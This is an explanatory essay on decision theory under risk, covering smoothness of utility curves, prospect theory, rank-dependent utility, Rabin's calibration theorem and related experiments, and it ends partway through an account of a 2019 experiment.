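# Can Smooth Utility Curves Represent Human Preferences Under Risk?

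## What a utility curve is and what smoothness means

Decision theory under risk is the study of choices in which the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. When the outcomes are sums of money, one can plot the function as a curve, with money on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical axis. Economists and decision analysts usually draw a smooth curve that bends gently, so that each extra dollar adds slightly less utility than the one before. They use it to work out how much insurance a household will buy, or what guaranteed sum someone would accept in place of a gamble. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have argued about whether people's preferences fit such a curve.

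The idea of utility goes back to a puzzle about a coin game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) recounts that Nicolas Bernoulli described the game in a letter of 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average prize, and there are infinitely many endings, so the average is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. In 1738, Nicolas's cousin Daniel proposed that people weigh the utility of money rather than the money itself. If utility grows as the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth exactly $4.

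### Lotteries and certainty equivalents

A lottery, or prospect, is a list of outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. This lottery's expected value, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $180. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted the same way: 0.5 times the utility of $100, plus 0.3 times that of $300, plus 0.2 times that of $200. According to expected utility theory, a person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

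Suppose a coin flip will leave someone with total wealth of either $100,000 or $25,000, and that this person's utility is the natural logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.513 and that of 25,000 about 10.127. Their average is 10.820, and the sum whose logarithm is 10.820 is $50,000. That sum is the certainty equivalent of the coin flip, the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good. The average wealth is $62,500, so this person would give up $12,500 on average to be rid of the risk. (An example in course notes from Ohio State University has the same proportions: wealth of 1 or 1/4, an average of 5/8, a certainty equivalent of 1/2.)

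One can also reverse the question by fixing the sure $50,000 and finding the chance of $100,000, with $25,000 otherwise, that the person considers just as good. The answer, 50%, is the probability equivalent of $50,000. If the person follows the theory, both procedures give the same curve.

The way a utility curve bends shows a person's attitude to risk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk*, a set of graduate lecture notes, defines a risk-averse person as one who always prefers getting a lottery's expected value for sure to playing the lottery. It shows that this holds exactly when the curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. The usual measure of how risk-averse someone is at a given wealth is the rate at which the slope falls, divided by the slope. For a logarithmic curve, this equals one over wealth, which is why richer people with this curve accept larger gambles.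 The measure is defined only where the curve has a slope and the slope has a rate of change, so it can't be computed at a corner.

### What the axioms deliver

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, called axioms, then one utility curve, with its values averaged by probability, can represent those preferences. The modern version of the theorem has four axioms.

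Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or finding them equally good. Transitivity requires that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Continuity requires that, for any three lotteries ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence, the most demanding of these axioms, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* illustrates this with a coin toss. On heads, the person faces the lottery of their choice, p or q, and on tails, a fixed lottery r. Since the person faces r on tails whichever they choose, r should not affect the choice between p and q.

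According to *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995), von Neumann and Morgenstern's founding book contains no explicit mention of independence, the condition that later critics attacked most. The omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952, although Jacob Marschak and John Nash had both published the condition in 1950.

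According to the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the person does. The proof builds this function by assigning utilities of 1 and 0 to the best and worst outcomes, say $100 and $0. The utility of any outcome in between is its probability equivalent, the chance of winning $100 rather than $0 that the person considers exactly as good as getting that outcome for sure. If $40 for sure is exactly as good as a 60% chance of $100, the utility of $40 is 0.6. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of $100. This reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of winning $100, which is its expected utility.

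Only the scale and zero point of a utility curve are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius put temperatures in the same order. Any other transformation can change the ranking. For example, if one person's utilities are the square roots of another's, the two people rank sure outcomes identically but take different gambles.

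Philosophers disagree about what utility numbers stand for. Some hold that utility measures something real, such as strength of desire. Others, along with most contemporary economists, treat it as only a convenient summary of preferences.

### Steps and corners are allowed

The construction does not tie the utility of $40 to the utility of $41. The analyst finds each number separately, and any pattern of numbers satisfies the axioms. The word "continuity" is misleading here because the axiom concerns probabilities, not money. In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor stated the axiom purely in terms of mixtures, so the theorem needs no notion of one lottery lying close to another, according to a teaching note on MIT OpenCourseWare.

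A woman needs $10,000 for an operation. Each dollar adds a hundred-thousandth of a unit to her utility, and reaching $10,000 adds one whole unit more. She ranks lotteries by their average utility, so her preferences satisfy all four axioms. For her, a coin flip between $8,000 and $12,000 has an average utility of 0.60, halfway between 0.08 and 1.12. No sure sum has that utility, because every amount under $10,000 has a utility below 0.1 and every amount from $10,000 upwards has a utility of at least 1.1. The coin flip therefore has no certainty equivalent, even though her preferences are consistent and its probability equivalent is easy to state.

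A corner, or kink, is a milder case, in which the curve has no gap but its slope changes abruptly. Imagine a man with $50,000 for whom a dollar above that level is worth half as much as a dollar below it. He would pay $250 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000, and $25 to avoid the same gamble over $100. With logarithmic utility and the same wealth, he would pay about $10 and about 10 cents. Making the gamble one tenth the size therefore reduces the payment to about one hundredth on the smooth curve, but only to one tenth at the corner. Economists call the pattern at the corner first-order risk aversion.

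This difference in behaviour is what smoothness means. Nielsen (1999), in *Differentiable von Neumann-Morgenstern utility*, proved that a risk-averse person's utility function is differentiable exactly when the premium the person would pay to avoid a small gamble, divided by the gamble's average absolute gain or loss, falls to zero as the gamble shrinks. For the logarithm, this ratio falls from 1% to 0.1% as the stake shrinks from $1,000 to $100, and it keeps falling. At the corner, it stays at 25% however small the stake. Nielsen's second test uses the chance of winning that a person requires before accepting a bet with an equal gain and loss. The man at the corner requires a two-in-three chance at any stake, while the person with the logarithmic curve requires 50.5% at $1,000 and 50.05% at $100.

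So smoothness is an additional claim about how people treat small risks, and experiments could refute it. Textbooks seldom present it that way. The MIT notes on risk attitudes include the line "I will assume that u is differentiable whenever needed", and Wolitzky, in *Attitudes toward Risk*, takes the expected-utility formula as given and then adds "Assume u increasing, differentiable." Nielsen notes that theorists almost always assume smoothness but had not expressed it in behavioural terms. Economists assume it because it lets them find the best amount of insurance or the best share of risky assets by differentiating expected utility and looking for the point where the slope is zero.

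### Smooth in what?

A utility curve over money is not the only thing that can be smooth, and people arguing about "smooth utility" often switch from one meaning to another.

Smoothness in outcomes is the property discussed so far. The utility of money has a definite slope at every sum, without steps or corners.

Smoothness in probabilities concerns how the weight on an outcome changes with its probability. Under expected utility the weight is the probability, so the value of a lottery changes at a constant rate as probability shifts from one outcome to another. This holds even for the woman whose utility curve has a step at $10,000. On a diagram of all lotteries over three fixed prizes, the lines joining equally good lotteries are straight and parallel, whatever the shape of the utility curve. A person who treats the change from 99% to certainty as more important than the change from 10%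 to 11%, as many do in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais, does not fit this pattern, but may still have a smooth utility of money.

Smoothness can also be defined over the whole distribution, treating the lottery as a single object whose value should change gradually when the lottery changes slightly. Whether it does can depend on what counts as a slight change, which could be moving a little probability between fixed prizes or shifting every prize by one cent. For the woman who needs the operation, the lottery's value changes gradually when probability moves but jumps when a prize rises from $9,999.99 to $10,000.

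### Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory

The best-known alternatives to expected utility keep a curve over outcomes and add a curve over probabilities. In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin first proposed in 1982, one lines the outcomes up from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Writing Pᵢ for the probability of receiving xᵢ or something better, the value of the lottery is

V = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] · w(P₂) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] · w(Pₙ).

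The weighting function w rises strictly from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, plus each step up in utility multiplied by the transformed probability of getting at least that far. If w leaves probabilities unchanged, this is expected utility, and with logarithmic utility the coin flip between $25,000 and $100,000 has a certainty equivalent of $50,000. If w(0.5) is 0.42 instead, the certainty equivalent falls to about $44,750.

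Weighting by rank fixes a problem with the older method, which transformed each probability separately and can give a plainly worse lottery a higher value. If a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.19 and a 20% chance gets 0.26, then two separate 10% chances, one of $100 and one of $99.99, have a total weight of 0.38. They therefore get a higher value than a single 20% chance of $100, even though they are worse. This violates first-order stochastic dominance, the rule that a lottery is better if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every payoff level and a higher chance of reaching some.

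A smooth utility curve and a smooth weighting function can still produce preferences that are not smooth. Suppose someone with $50,000 has logarithmic utility and a weighting function that is smooth everywhere, with w(0.5) = 0.42. This person would pay about $170 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $1,000, and about $16 when the stake is $100. The payment shrinks roughly in proportion to the stake, as it did for the man with the corner in his utility curve, although neither curve here has a corner. This happens because the worse outcome always gets the larger weight, whether it comes from heads or tails.

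Prospect theory adds a reference point, the outcome from which a person counts gains and losses. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) combined it with rank-dependent weighting, using one weighting function, w⁺, for gains and another, w⁻, for losses. A gain's decision weight is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. A loss's decision weight is w⁻ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the chance of doing strictly worse. The value of the lottery is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. In the paper's example, someone rolls a die, receives the number shown in dollars if it is even, and pays that amount if it is odd. The $6 prize gets the weight w⁺(1/6), the $4 prize w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the $2 prize w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3).

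For the curves they chose simple formulas, given here with the median parameters that they estimated:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses;

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61) for gains, and w⁻(p) is the same expression with 0.69 in place of 0.61.

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter less as gains and losses grow. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who in three one-hour sessions chose repeatedly between a lottery and a series of sure amounts. Their answers were noisy, and when the same lottery came up in a later session, the certainty equivalents from the two sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average.

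With these parameters, we can compute a certainty equivalent for any chance of winning $100 and compare it with the median implied by the students' choices.

| Chance of $100 | Expected value | Students' median | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $37 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $53 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $77 |

The agreement is close except at 5%, but it is weaker for lotteries that mix gains with losses. The median student wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. The formula gives about $274 with the median parameters, which together need not describe any one person.

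Two places on these curves matter for the question of smoothness, and the first is the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman describe a value function that "changes slope abruptly at zero", and their data show the change rather well. They started from an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 and lowered the bad outcome by $30. To make up for it, the students wanted the good outcome raised by $62. Then the experimenters shifted everything up by $70, so that no loss was possible, and again lowered the bad outcome by $30. Now $29 was enough. A smooth curve over total wealth could hardly bend so much within $70. The corner here also differs from the $50,000 corner in the earlier example, because it sits wherever the person's reference point is and moves when that moves. (Strictly speaking, an exponent below 1 makes the curve vertical at zero from both sides. At any equal distance from zero,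 the slope for losses is 2.25 times the slope for gains.)

The other problem is at the ends of the probability scale. The fitted w⁺ turns a 1% chance into a weight of 0.055 and a 99% chance into 0.912. The function is smooth between 0 and 1, but its slope grows without limit as the probability approaches either end. It is doubtful how far the formula can be trusted there. Tversky and Kahneman call the weighting function "not well-behaved near the endpoints", since people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. They consider the formula a good approximation only between 5% and 95%, which excludes the small probabilities involved in catastrophe insurance and lottery tickets.

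Their estimates also count against rank-dependent utility without a reference point. That model links the weighting functions for gains and losses, so anyone who gives an even chance of a gain less than half the weight must give an even chance of a loss more than half, but all 25 students gave both less than half.

### Describing, judging and advising

A utility curve can serve three purposes. Used descriptively, it summarises or predicts what people choose. Used normatively, it is part of an account of what a rational person would choose. Used prescriptively, it helps an adviser tell a particular client what to do, given what that client wants.

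Success at one job is weak evidence of success at the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that expected utility still has wide support as a standard of rational choice, but that researchers no longer generally accept it as a description of behaviour. It also has critics as a standard, including philosophers who think that a rational person may be averse to risk in ways that no utility curve can express. Tversky and Kahneman offered prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". An experiment that shows people overweighting small probabilities supports prospect theory as a description, but does not show that anyone should overweight them.

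Some later writers have used the same theory both to predict decisions and to recommend them. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) developed algorithms that find the best plan for a series of decisions, as measured by prospect theory. They want a theory that can "predict or prescribe decisions that align with human preferences". Their opening example compares a safe bet, with a 95% chance of €20, and a risky one, with a 51% chance of a €50 net gain, a 5% chance of no change and a 44% chance of losing €5. The safe bet scores 11.07 under prospect theory and the risky one 10.19, which matches what they say most people choose, even though the risky bet has higher average winnings (€23.30 against €19).

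They conclude that expected utility cannot explain such choices, which goes too far. The comparison uses a straight line as the utility function, but a logarithmic curve favours the safe bet for someone whose total wealth is €50, though it favours the risky one at €100. Even if most people take the safe bet, an adviser still has to find out whether a given client would, on reflection, want a plan to give extra weight to the 5% chance of winning nothing.

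The woman who needs $10,000 shows the opposite mismatch. If an economist pools the choices of thousands of people, each with a different threshold or none, a smooth curve may describe the group very well. But an adviser who used that curve for her could talk her out of a gamble that might pay for her operation.

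## What the mathematics says for and against smooth curves

If a utility curve is smooth, a short calculation gives how much a person would pay to avoid any small risk. That amount is so low that many people's choices contradict it.

### The price of a small risk

HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines the risk premium as the most that a person would give up to avoid a risk. It equals the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent. For a person with logarithmic utility, the risk premium on a coin flip between $25,000 and $100,000 is $12,500.

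Suppose a person with wealth w faces a gamble ε that has an average of zero and a variance (average squared gain or loss) of σ². The premium π is the sum that makes a certain reduction in wealth exactly as bad as the gamble:

u(w − π) = E[u(w + ε)],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Near w, a smooth curve lies close to its tangent, and closer still to a parabola with the same slope and the same bend. On the left, π is small and the tangent is accurate enough, giving u(w) − π · u′(w). On the right the tangent won't do, because gains and losses along a straight line cancel out. The parabola gives u(w) + ½σ² · u″(w). Setting the two sides equal yields

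π ≈ ½σ² · [−u″(w) / u′(w)].

John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow published this approximation in the 1960s. The expression in square brackets is the usual measure of risk aversion. For a person with logarithmic utility and $50,000 in wealth, the premium is half the variance divided by 50,000.

| Even chance of gaining or losing | Approximate premium | Exact premium |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
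| $1,000 | $10 | $10 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| $40,000 | $16,000 | $20,000 |

The approximation is excellent until the stake becomes a large part of the person's wealth.

Because of this result, a single number can describe how risk-averse someone is at a given level of wealth. The number for a square-root curve is half that for a logarithmic curve, and so is the premium for a small gamble. Pratt also proved that if one person's number is higher than another's at every level of wealth, that person will pay more to avoid any gamble, large or small. The number depends on the curve being smooth, but people's risk aversion can be compared without smoothness. Machina (2000) points out in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries* that the standard ways of saying that one person is more risk-averse than another, such as lower certainty equivalents or a more concave curve, remain equivalent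 when the curves have corners.

It also makes it easier to find the best choice. Imagine a person with logarithmic utility who can stake any amount a on a fair coin, winning $1.10 for every dollar staked or losing the dollar. Expected utility is ½ ln(w + 1.1a) + ½ ln(w − a). It is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

1.1 / (w + 1.1a) = 1 / (w − a),

and the solution is a = w/22. With $50,000, the best stake is $2,273. At a stake of zero, the slope of expected utility is positive, and this is true of every smooth curve when the bet has a positive average. Someone with a smooth curve who starts from a certain level of wealth will therefore always take a favourable bet if the stake is small enough.

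A third benefit is that smoothness can limit the error in estimating utilities between a few measured points. If the bend of the curve never exceeds some limit, a straight line between two measured points misses the curve by at most that limit times the squared distance between the points, divided by eight. Halving the distance cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. Without such a limit, the estimate can be badly wrong. For the woman who needs $10,000 for an operation, the utilities of $8,000 and $12,000 are 0.08 and 1.12. A straight line between them puts the utility of $9,900 at 0.57 instead of the correct 0.099.

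### Smooth preferences without independence

In 1982 Mark Machina showed that many of these benefits survive when a person violates the independence axiom. He dropped the axiom but kept a form of smoothness over whole lotteries called Fréchet differentiability. As he restates the result in *Payoff Kinks*, each lottery P has its own "local utility function" u(x; P). When the lottery changes slightly, its value changes by the change in the average of u(x; P), plus an error that shrinks faster than the change in the lottery. Just as a curved surface looks flat from close up, preferences that are smooth in this sense look like expected utility for small changes around any given lottery.

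Suppose someone values a lottery at its average in dollars minus one hundredth of its variance. An even chance of $0 or $100 has an average of 50 and a variance of 2,500, so it is worth the same to them as $25 for sure. Independence implies that an even chance of receiving either this lottery or the $25 should also be worth $25, but under this rule it is worth $23.44. No single utility curve can therefore represent this person's preferences. Yet when comparing lotteries close to one with average μ, the person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is x − 0.01(x − μ)², a parabola that shifts with μ.

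Local utilities can also settle questions about large changes, because a large change can be built from many small ones. A person with smooth preferences never objects to a first-order stochastically dominating change if and only if none of the local utility functions slopes downwards. The person dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged if and only if all the local utility functions are concave. In the example, each parabola is concave but starts to fall $50 above the lottery's average, so the rule can violate dominance. A free ticket with a 1% chance of $200 has an average of 2 and a variance of 396, so the rule values it at −$1.96, which is worse than having no ticket. The local utility function at a sure $0 gives an estimate of −$2.

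The main objection to smooth curves is that rank-dependent preferences, the most popular alternative to expected utility, are not Fréchet differentiable except in the special case where they reduce to expected utility. Chew Soo Hong, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed this in 1987. Machina traces the failure to outcomes that tie. For example, a person who has $50,000 for certain has the same amount whether a coin lands heads or tails. If this person gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.42, an extra dollar on heads alone is worth about 42 cents, because heads becomes the better outcome. An extra dollar on tails alone is worth the same. But an extra dollar on both is worth a full dollar, not the 84 cents that ordinary calculus would give by adding the separate effects.

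Machina proves that some such failure occurs at every lottery if the weighting function is not a straight line, even when it and the utility curve are both smooth. This happens because one can always split an outcome's probability into parts and change each part's payoff separately. A rank-dependent lottery value still changes smoothly with the probabilities, however, so local utility functions exist, though they have corners at the lottery's own payoffs. Chew, Karni and Safra showed that the tests for dominance and for aversion to spread still work. Most of the results that fail concern changes to the payoffs themselves, such as those an investor makes by buying more of a risky asset.

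So whether violations of independence are a reason to give up smooth methods depends on how people violate it. They may depart from expected utility gradually across all lotteries, as Machina assumed in 1982, or their departures may be concentrated at the points where outcomes change rank, as in rank-dependent utility. Fréchet differentiability also allows corners in the utility of money. Preferences with an ordinary corner at $50,000 satisfy it but are not smooth in outcomes, though the woman's step at $10,000 would violate it.

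### Near-indifference to small risks

A drawback of the approximation that makes smooth curves convenient is that the premium almost vanishes for small bets, because it depends on the square of the stake. The person with $50,000, who would pay only 10 cents to avoid the $100 gamble, would accept a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $100.21.

Many people want far more than that. Someone with logarithmic utility and total wealth w refuses a coin flip to win $110 or lose $100 only if (w + 110)(w − 100) is no greater than w², which means w is $1,100 or less. Households that pay extra for a lower insurance deductible face a similar decision.

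A curve that bends more than the logarithm can explain why a person with $50,000 refuses the bet, but it also implies extreme caution about larger gambles. The logarithm belongs to a family of curves for which the measure of risk aversion, multiplied by wealth, is the same at every wealth. That product is 1 for the logarithm and has to be about 46 for the person to refuse. Someone with such a curve would value the coin flip between $25,000 and $100,000 at only about $25,400, which means they would give up an even chance of an extra $75,000 for about $400.

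### Rabin's calibration theorem

That example depends on a particular family of curves, and a different formula might do better. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin published a theorem that applies to every concave curve over wealth. Its premise is that a person refuses the $100–$110 bet at every level of wealth. For an expected-utility maximiser, refusing means that the $110 gain adds no more utility than the $100 loss takes away:

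u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

On a concave curve, the slope is never steeper further up. The left side is therefore at least 110 times the slope at w + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the slope at w − 100. Combining these gives

u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) · u′(w − 100).

The two points are $210 apart. Since the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the slope must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every additional $210.

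Now let s be the slope at the person's present wealth. The first $210 of any gain adds at most 210s to utility, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. Even if the gain is infinite, the total cannot exceed

210s · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210s · 11 = 2,310s.

As wealth falls, the slope rises instead. The first $210 lost lowers utility by at least 210s, and each further $210 lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Together, k such steps lower utility by at least 2,100s · (1.1^k − 1). This bound is about 1,992s after seven steps, and after eight it is about 2,401s, more than any gain can add. Eight steps are $1,680, so this person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum, however large.

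Rabin's more careful version of the argument brings the loss down to $1,000. Comparing average slopes over successive stretches of $110, which also fall by at least a factor of 10/11 each time, lowers it to $880. The figure can't go below about $763, because a person with an exponential curve just bent enough to refuse the original bet would still accept some bets with smaller losses. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) states the result at a tenth of the size, where a person who always refuses to risk $10 to gain $11 must refuse to risk $100 for any gain.

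The proof does not require the outcome to be money. Lipman and Attema (2019), in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, note that many health economists assume expected utility with a concave curve, and that under this assumption refusing moderate gambles over health would have equally absurd implications.

The proof doesn't require a smooth curve either. If the curve has corners, the same argument works with the slope on the appropriate side of each point. Rabin's criticism therefore applies to any concave curve, smooth or not, that assigns utilities to total wealth and doesn't shift when the person becomes richer or poorer.

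### Why a corner has to move with the person

A corner does solve the problem at one level of wealth. *First order versus second order risk aversion* (Segal and Spivak, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of risk aversion. In the first-order kind, the premium shrinks in proportion to the stake. In the second-order kind, which the Arrow–Pratt formula implies, it shrinks with the square of the stake. *'First-order' risk aversion* (Epstein and Zin, 1990) describes the first premium as proportional to the standard deviation and the second as proportional to the variance. The difference is large for small risks. A standard deviation of 2% corresponds to a variance of 0.04%, which is fifty times smaller.

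First-order risk aversion explains why someone might refuse a slightly favourable bet however small the stake. For example, the man whose utility curve halves in slope at $50,000 always wants the possible gain to be at least twice the possible loss. A later paper, *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability* (Segal and Spivak, 1996), extended the connection beyond expected utility by showing that first-order risk aversion is equivalent to a certain lack of differentiability in some of Machina's local utility functions.

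But the man's corner is at $50,000, so if he inherits $300, it no longer affects a $100 bet. His curve is straight above the corner, so he would then pay nothing to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $100. Machina finds a similar fragility in insurance. When a seller charges more than the average loss, a buyer with a smooth curve never insures fully. A buyer with a single corner does, but only at exactly one such price for any given starting position.

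Adding more corners doesn't help much. The slope of a concave curve drops at each corner and never rises, so the drops at different corners cover separate ranges of slopes. Each range contains a fraction that the others don't, and mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a list. A concave curve therefore has at most countably many corners, and none at almost every level of wealth. Machina cites a stronger result by Safra and Uzi Segal, who proved that expected-utility and Fréchet differentiable preferences are second-order risk-averse at almost every wealth level.

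A curve with only countably many corners could still have one at every cent, and bank balances come in whole cents. The calibration argument rules this out. For a person to refuse 11-to-10 odds at the smallest stakes, the slope must fall at the corner to at most 10/11 of its previous value. With a corner at every cent, someone who became one dollar richer would pass 100 corners and value further money at less than a ten-thousandth as much as before.

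Machina observes that tax brackets, the possibility of bankruptcy and plans to buy something large and indivisible can all put corners in the utility curve at particular sums. These corners may explain why people near those sums are cautious, but they can't explain why people with very different amounts of money refuse the same small bet. To explain that, the corner has to be at each person's current wealth, as it is in prospect theory. If the curve is straight on both sides of that point and a loss counts twice as much as a gain, a person at any wealth refuses to risk losing $100 for an equal chance of winning $110. The same person will risk $1,000 for an equal chance of winning anything over $2,000, so the theory no longer predicts absurd refusals of larger bets.

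### Does anyone refuse at every wealth level?

Critics have questioned Rabin's premise that a person would refuse the same bet across a wide range of wealth. No experimenter has observed one person refusing it both when poor and when a millionaire, and a person with logarithmic utility would accept it once their wealth exceeded $1,100. A refusal observed at one level of wealth therefore does not show that the person would refuse at others.

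However, the argument also works with much weaker assumptions. It requires only that the curve is concave and that someone with $50,000 would refuse the $100–$110 bet at any wealth between $49,000 and $60,000. At $60,000, an extra dollar is then worth less than a five-thousandth of its starting value to them, and the person must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,100 or gaining $3 million. They could avoid this conclusion only if they started accepting the small bet after a modest rise in wealth.

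Bleichrodt and colleagues think this is unlikely. They argue that if most students who are €11 richer than a given student refuse the bet, that student would probably also refuse it if he or she had €11 more. This uses differences between people to infer how one person would change, but the inference is reasonable for such small differences in wealth.

In 2013 James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and two colleagues also reported direct evidence from experiments in which students chose between a sure sum and an even chance of somewhat more or somewhat less. In one, 41 German students were offered sure sums from €3,000 to €110,000, or an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. The experimenters could offer such stakes because an arrangement with a casino gave each student only a small chance of being paid. Most students preferred the sure sum throughout the range. Most of a group of 30 Indian students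 also preferred the sure sum to an even chance of 30 rupees more or 20 less, as did most of another 40 offered 90 more or 50 less. Fifty rupees was then about a day's pay. These choices contradict a concave curve over wealth, but they do not show why the students made them. A student may, for example, have treated a sure €50,000 as a reference point and the €100 as a loss from it.

### Utility of income

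Cox and Sadiraj gave a different reply in 2006, arguing that Rabin's conclusion holds for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income. The axioms do not specify what an outcome is. If outcomes are gains and losses, the $100–$110 bet always falls on the same part of the curve, whatever the person's wealth. Refusing it at a thousand levels of wealth then yields one inequality instead of a thousand, so there is no series to sum. Schechter (2006) took up this reply in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*.

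This argument is logically correct, and it limits what Rabin refuted. A major drawback is that a curve over income can assign different utilities to the same final wealth, such as when one person gains $900 and another starts with $1,000 more but loses $100. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard utility of income as reference dependence under another name. Schechter's evidence is consistent with this view. She combined choices over moderate stakes in an experiment in Paraguay with survey data on the participants' incomes, and concluded that they judged the experimental payoffs without adding them to the rest of their money, which economists call narrow bracketing.

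Strictly speaking, a curve over income could be smooth. A person will refuse both the $10–$11 bet and the $100–$110 bet if the curve bends sharply enough within a few dollars of zero and is nearly straight elsewhere. An analyst could distinguish such a bend from a corner only by using bets smaller than that range. But the bend, like a corner, has to move with the reference point, so it doesn't help an analyst who wants a gentle curve over a household's total wealth.

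### Background risk and other theories

People's wealth is uncertain even before anyone offers them a bet, because they may lose a job or their house may fall in value. Under expected utility, this uncertainty makes no difference to Rabin's argument. Averaging a person's utility over all the background possibilities gives a new utility curve. An average of concave curves is concave, so the theorem applies to the new curve too.

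Background risk matters much more for rank-dependent utility, which otherwise offers an easy explanation of the refusals. If utility is a straight line and the better of two equally likely outcomes gets a weight of less than 10/21, or about 0.476, a person refuses to risk $100 for $110 at every wealth, with no absurd consequences for large bets. Tversky and Kahneman's fitted weight for an even chance of a gain, 0.42, is low enough. (It isn't low enough for the Indian students, whose bets require weights of at most 0.40 and 0.36 if utility is straight.)

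Suppose a person's utility curve is a straight line and their weighting function is w(p) = 0.68p + 0.32p², which gives an even chance a weight of 0.42. The value of a lottery is then its average minus 0.16 times the average gap between two independent draws from it. The $100–$110 bet has an average of $5 and an average gap of $105, so its value is −$11.80 and the person refuses. Now suppose the person's wealth is uncertain, with every sum between $40,000 and $60,000 equally likely. The average gap between two draws is about $6,667, and adding the bet increases it by only about $1.10, so taking the bet is worth $4.82 and the person accepts. The background risk largely determines which outcomes rank as good or bad, and the coin hardly changes that ranking.

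Rank-dependent weighting explains the refusals only if people set their other risks aside when they consider the bet. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Their results assume, roughly, that the person would still refuse the small bet when already facing various background risks. Peter Wakker, one of Bleichrodt's co-authors, has objected that this assumption is strong and implausible as a description of behaviour. David Freeman argued in 2015 that rank-dependent utility can still explain the refusals when there is background risk, if the person does not merge the two risks into a single lottery. Keeping the risks separate in this way is another kind of narrow bracketing.

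Sadiraj also found a version of the paradox that is based on probabilities instead of money. Suppose that someone who has any given chance of winning $100, and otherwise gets nothing, would rather add 20 percentage points of chance of winning $40 than 10 points of chance of winning $100. If the utility curve is a straight line, each successive 10 points of probability must then carry at least 1.5 times the weight of the 10 points before. Adding up the weights shows that a 50% chance of $100 is worth less than $12. If the preference also holds when the additions are 2 points and 1 point instead of 20 and 10, a 50% chance of $100 is worth less than a millionth of a dollar.

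Cox and his colleagues also tested choices of this dual kind. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, loss aversion can prevent the absurd conclusions if utility and probability weights are otherwise linear. But losses would have to count at least three times as much as gains for the German students and at least five times as much for an Indian group, well above the usual estimate of about two. Theories that transform both money and probabilities are less vulnerable to these conclusions than theories that transform only one, because neither curve has to account for all of a person's caution.

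### An experiment on the cause

Bleichrodt and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment to separate the possible causes. They recruited 77 students in Rotterdam, paid each a €10 fee, and drew two students in each session to play out one of their choices for real money. When offered an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, 88% refused.

To test probability weighting, the experimenters first measured, for each student, the chance of winning that would carry a weight of one half under rank-dependent utility. The average was 63%. They then offered each student the same bet with that student's own chance of winning. At 63%, the bet has an average gain of €3.23, and someone with rank-dependent preferences and a nearly straight utility curve should accept it, but 74% of the students refused. The experimenters also measured the chance of winning at which the gain and the loss would carry equal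 weight under prospect theory. It averaged 52%, so the correction was small, and 87% refused the corrected bet.

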